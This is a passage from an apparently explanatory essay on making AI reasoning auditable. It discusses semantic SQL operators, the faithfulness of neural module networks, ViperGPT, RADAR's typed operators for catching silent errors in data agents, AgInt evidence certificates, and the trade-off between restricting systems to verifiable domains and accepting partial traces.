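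If an auditor asks the model about complaint 3 again and gets the same answer, that shows only that the model is consistent. The auditor can learn more if the log saves the model's answers, by changing them one at a time and rerunning the rest of the program. If "nearly burned himself" counts as being hurt, the result changes to complaint 3. A "yes" for complaint 2 would make complaint 2 the result, and a "no" for complaint 1 would leave no result. Changing the answer for complaint 4 has no effect because it cost less than the current result. With thousands of complaints, the auditor would need to read only the current result and the complaints that cost at least as much.

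The software can complicate this check. When a column has a fixed list of permitted values, SUQL redefines the equals sign to use a model to match values. A search for "coffee" then finds restaurants listed under "coffee & tea" or "cafe". This is convenient, but a line that looks like ordinary SQL may depend on a model's output. SUQL also saves time by first retrieving the texts most similar to the question and running the model only on those, so a log has to show which texts the model never processed.

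Systems with semantic operators sometimes offer accuracy guarantees, which are easy to mistake for guarantees that the answers are correct. *Semantic Operators* compares each fast method with a slow "gold" algorithm, such as one in which a strong model reads every row, and guarantees a chosen level of agreement between the two with a chosen probability. If the strong model wrongly labels the boy in complaint 3 as hurt, a fast method that repeats the mistake still satisfies the guarantee. *PROBE* (2026), which also speeds up such queries, states that the model's labels "are not assumed to be ground truth".

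Ranking has a further problem because the model's comparisons can contradict each other. *Semantic Operators* defines a ranking as an order in which the model would choose each item over every later one, and its algorithm looks for this order by having the model compare pairs. If the model rates complaint 1 as more serious than 2, 2 as more serious than 3, and 3 as more serious than 1, no such order exists. The algorithm will still return an order, which may depend on which pairs it compared.

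### Whether modules do what their names say

ANSWER is at least a separate call with a stated question. The functions in a neural module network, such as the "find" and "relate" learned by Andreas and colleagues' network, are small networks that usually learn together from the final answers alone. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such modules perform the operations they are named after.

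One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both sets and compares the counts. The researchers supplied correct programs, so any fault had to lie in the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should select. The researchers measured faithfulness as the F1 score between these boxes and the ones the module selected. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposed boxes missed some objects.

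| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | |
| Modules, with a "count" that can see the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a "count" that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| The most faithful version | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network in the second row was almost as accurate as one without modules, but its intermediate results matched its program poorly. On the sentence about dogs, it gave the right answer although "find" had missed one of the dogs. "Find" had taken over part of the work of "filter". A powerful "count" module makes the mismatch worse because it can use the image to do the other modules' work. When "count" can only add up what it receives, the earlier modules have to select the right objects.

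The most faithful version used a simple "count" module, trained "find" and "filter" on labelled objects first, and gave each module only its own part of the sentence. Before that last change, "find[llamas]" had missed every llama in one image, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating.

Some of the remaining unfaithfulness was ordinary error. The most faithful version averaged 0.71 on finding dogs but 0.05 on finding safety pins, which are rare in the data. A low score can therefore mean that a module does a different job from the one in its name or that it does the right job badly, and in both cases an auditor can't rely on the name.

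The researchers also tested a network that answers questions about paragraphs. Its programs could use a module called "extract-answer", which produces an answer directly from the text. Removing this module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9, where lower is better, but reduced the F1 of the answers from 63.5 to 60.8. Another version, trained with some correct programs and some expected module outputs, did better than both, with a faithfulness score of 6.5 and an F1 of 65.7.

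### Evidence from later systems

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) avoids joint training by having a language model write Python that calls existing vision and language models. For "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program finds 8 muffins and 2 children, then divides 8 by 2 in Python. Surís and colleagues cite the 2020 results as a weakness of module networks and write that their own approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

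This is true of the division and of the flow of results from one step to the next. The detector was trained separately, so it also can't learn to leave its work to a later step. But it can still miss muffins. If it found 7, the program would return 3, and someone could catch the mistake by looking at the picture. A wrong answer from a language model may be harder to catch. To pick out a drink with zero alcohol, ViperGPT uses one model to name each drink in the picture and a language model to answer from memory whether a drink of that name contains alcohol. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about images, ViperGPT was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 44.7% for one of its vision models alone.

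Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 measurement on systems from 2025 or 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of Binder's errors and found that 64 came from programs with the wrong meaning and 15 from correct programs that returned wrong results. Most errors in *GeoScope*, the satellite-image system, seemed to come from something other than the programs. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) proposes measures of whether the visual steps in a model's reasoning are relevant and sufficient for its answer, but GPT-4o does the scoring, so the results depend on how well one model can evaluate another.

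The old test is also a poor fit for some newer systems. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) uses the same image-pair dataset as Subramanian and colleagues. Its programs for that dataset have three functions: one answers any question about an image, one evaluates an expression and one returns the result. The first function has no narrower job to test than answering questions, so an auditor can only check its answers one by one.

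### Agents that write code or call tools

An agent that writes its own Python can do almost any calculation, and anyone with the same data can rerun the code. However, code can run without crashing and still answer the wrong question. In *Fail Loudly* (September 2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues define a silent error as a result that looks normal but is wrong. They examined 580 tasks on which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR had scored zero and found silent errors in 405. In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Instead of matching them by rank, it paired every entry in one with every entry in the other, which produced a table with 25 rows instead of five.

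Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which makes an agent work through eight typed operators, meaning that each takes a fixed set of arguments and returns known kinds of information.

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Discover | Searches for relevant files |
| Bash | Runs a command to inspect files |
| Scan | Loads a table |
| UnionScan | Stacks several tables into one |
| Probe | Lists a column's values, range and gaps |
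| Query | Runs SQL |
| Python | Runs any Python code |
| Answer | Submits a result and checks its type |

Before a Query runs, conventional software compares it with what earlier steps found. If Probe has listed every value in a country column and the list contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects a search for "United States" and shows the agent the real values. If the agent has seen only part of the column, the software lets the search run, since the value might be in the rest. It also rejects unknown column names and requires the agent to specify how rows match when it combines two tables. When a filtered query returns nothing, the agent gets a diagnosis and decides whether the empty result is right.

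With the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in every system, the scores were:

| Benchmark | DS-STAR | RADAR without these checks | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 48.4 | 64.6 | 72.3 |
| DA-Code | 46.4 | 50.6 | 52.9 |
| DABStep | 32.9 | 42.2 | 52.4 |

Across the 1,054 tasks in these benchmarks, DS-STAR made 405 silent errors, RADAR made 289, and RADAR without its checks made 377. Errors in transforming data fell the most, from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, while errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is expected because software can detect a join with no matching condition but can't determine which year the question is about. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave the interpretation of the question to the model, and more than a quarter of RADAR's tasks still ended in a silent error. The Bash and Python operators also let the agent do work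 that the checks on SQL don't cover.

### Rules that decide what counts as evidence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, published in October, apply fixed rules to an agent's conclusions as well as to its operations. Their system, AgInt, answers questions about code, such as whether a proposed change will pass its tests. The model fills in a structured record called a certificate, one claim at a time. Conventional software decides whether to admit each claim and gives it one of these grades:

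| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Open | Nothing yet |
| Filled | The model has written something |
| Cited | The claim refers to a line of code that exists |
| Witnessed | The software has run the code and observed the event |

The model chooses what to investigate and when to propose a verdict. The software rejects the verdict if a required claim is missing or the certificate contradicts the verdict. For example, the model can't accept a code change after recording that one of the tests would fail. It also can't raise a claim's grade to "witnessed" just by writing that it reproduced a bug. Anyone with the certificate and the code can later recompute the grades and the decision without the model.

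AgInt performs well when it can run the code. In a test on 142 pairs of small programs, each with a buggy version and a fixed version, it confirmed the bug in every buggy version and in none of the fixed ones. On 475 real warnings about one type of bug, it confirmed 293, compared with 253 for an agent with an ordinary command line.

When the agent may only read the code, the certificates are much weaker evidence. A "cited" grade shows that the cited line exists, but not that it supports the claim. On 128 code changes, half good and half bad, AgInt raised the accuracy of the model GLM-5 from 55% to 63%, mostly by rejecting more of the bad ones. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was so small that the researchers claim no effect. On a harder set of 200, also evenly split, GLM-5 scored 50.7% with AgInt, about the same as guessing, so a certificate that satisfies every rule can still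 support an unreliable verdict.

### Why wider coverage costs checks

A language with a few exactly defined functions can answer only a few kinds of question, but a reader can learn all of it and an executor can determine the result of every step. To cover more tasks, designers have to add functions, and some of these, such as "was anyone hurt?", have no exact definition. The programs also get longer. The Neural Symbolic Machine's programs had at most three expressions, while the typical solution in the harder of He and colleagues' two sets of code changes has 844 lines.

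Errors in the uncheckable steps add up. Suppose the answer is right only if every such step is right, and each of these steps is independently right 95% of the time. The answer is then right 86% of the time with three such steps, 60% with ten, and 36% with twenty.

Subramanian and colleagues' shortcut module is direct evidence of this trade-off, since it made the answers more accurate but the modules less faithful. Their version with extra training data improved both accuracy and faithfulness, so labelling more data can sometimes make programs easier to check without making their answers less accurate.

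A narrower language isn't always safer, either. Without ANSWER, the program for the kettle complaints might have ranked them by cost alone and returned the ruined kitchen floor. An auditor could rerun every step of that program, but the ranking would still not account for the scalded hand. Binder's lower rate of spurious programs also suggests this. A program with one model call is harder to check than one with none, but much easier to check than a model that reads all the complaints and picks one.

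### Restrict the system or accept a partial trace

The best argument for restricting AI systems to checkable domains is that their correctness then doesn't depend on the model. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, a May paper with the same title as the one on AgInt, describe the appeal of this approach in program analysis. A model proposes something formal, such as a step in a proof, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects it. If the verifier is sound, even a careless or deceptive model can't get a false proof accepted, though it can waste computation. Sterling's design for healthcare billing relies on the same separation, with software rejecting any proposal that breaks a formal rule.

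Readers may also trust partial traces more than they should. Someone who sees exact SQL around an ANSWER call may extend their confidence in the SQL to the model's opinion, and a "cited" grade looks like support even when the cited line is irrelevant. A system that doesn't rank complaints by seriousness can't mislead anyone in this way. It could still list the kettle complaints by cost and leave the judgement to the manager.

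However, a system restricted in this way would turn away many ordinary questions. Biswal and colleagues argue that queries expressible in conventional database operations cover only a small part of what users want to know. When Liu and colleagues collected questions about restaurants from crowd workers, more than 49% needed both structured data and free text. People who get no answer may ask a chatbot instead, which leaves no executed steps to check.

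Formalising more tasks would reduce refusals, but it is difficult. In *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning*, Anantharangachar (2026) tries to turn mathematical reasoning into steps that software can replay. The main obstacles were building the formal states and meeting the conditions on each step, even though mathematics is much closer to a formal language than a customer's complaint is.

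Mitchell and Wang argue for partial traces as a "middle ground" for questions that no verifier can settle. One of their examples is whether an outside software library is safe when its source code is unavailable and the evidence has to come from documentation and security notices. They propose splitting the question into small claims and rating the evidence for and against each one separately as absent, weak or strong. A claim can have weak support and strong evidence against it at the same time, so the record shows conflicting evidence that a single verdict would hide.

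In Mitchell and Wang's worked example, a broad search of a library's documentation finds weak evidence that the library is safe. A problem elsewhere in the program then leads the model to search again with a narrower question, and it finds strong evidence against the library's safety. The example uses invented libraries, and Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system. The model also decides what counts as strong evidence. Since the recorded strength can only rise, a mistaken rating of "strong" would stay in the record.

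A partial trace could help people judge whether a summary of a dispute is fair. Software could log which documents the model read, link each sentence to a passage and confirm that every quotation is exact. The summary could pass all these checks and still give one side three paragraphs and the other a single clause. But someone who thought it unfair could use the trace to find passages the model read but left out, and show them to whoever has to decide.
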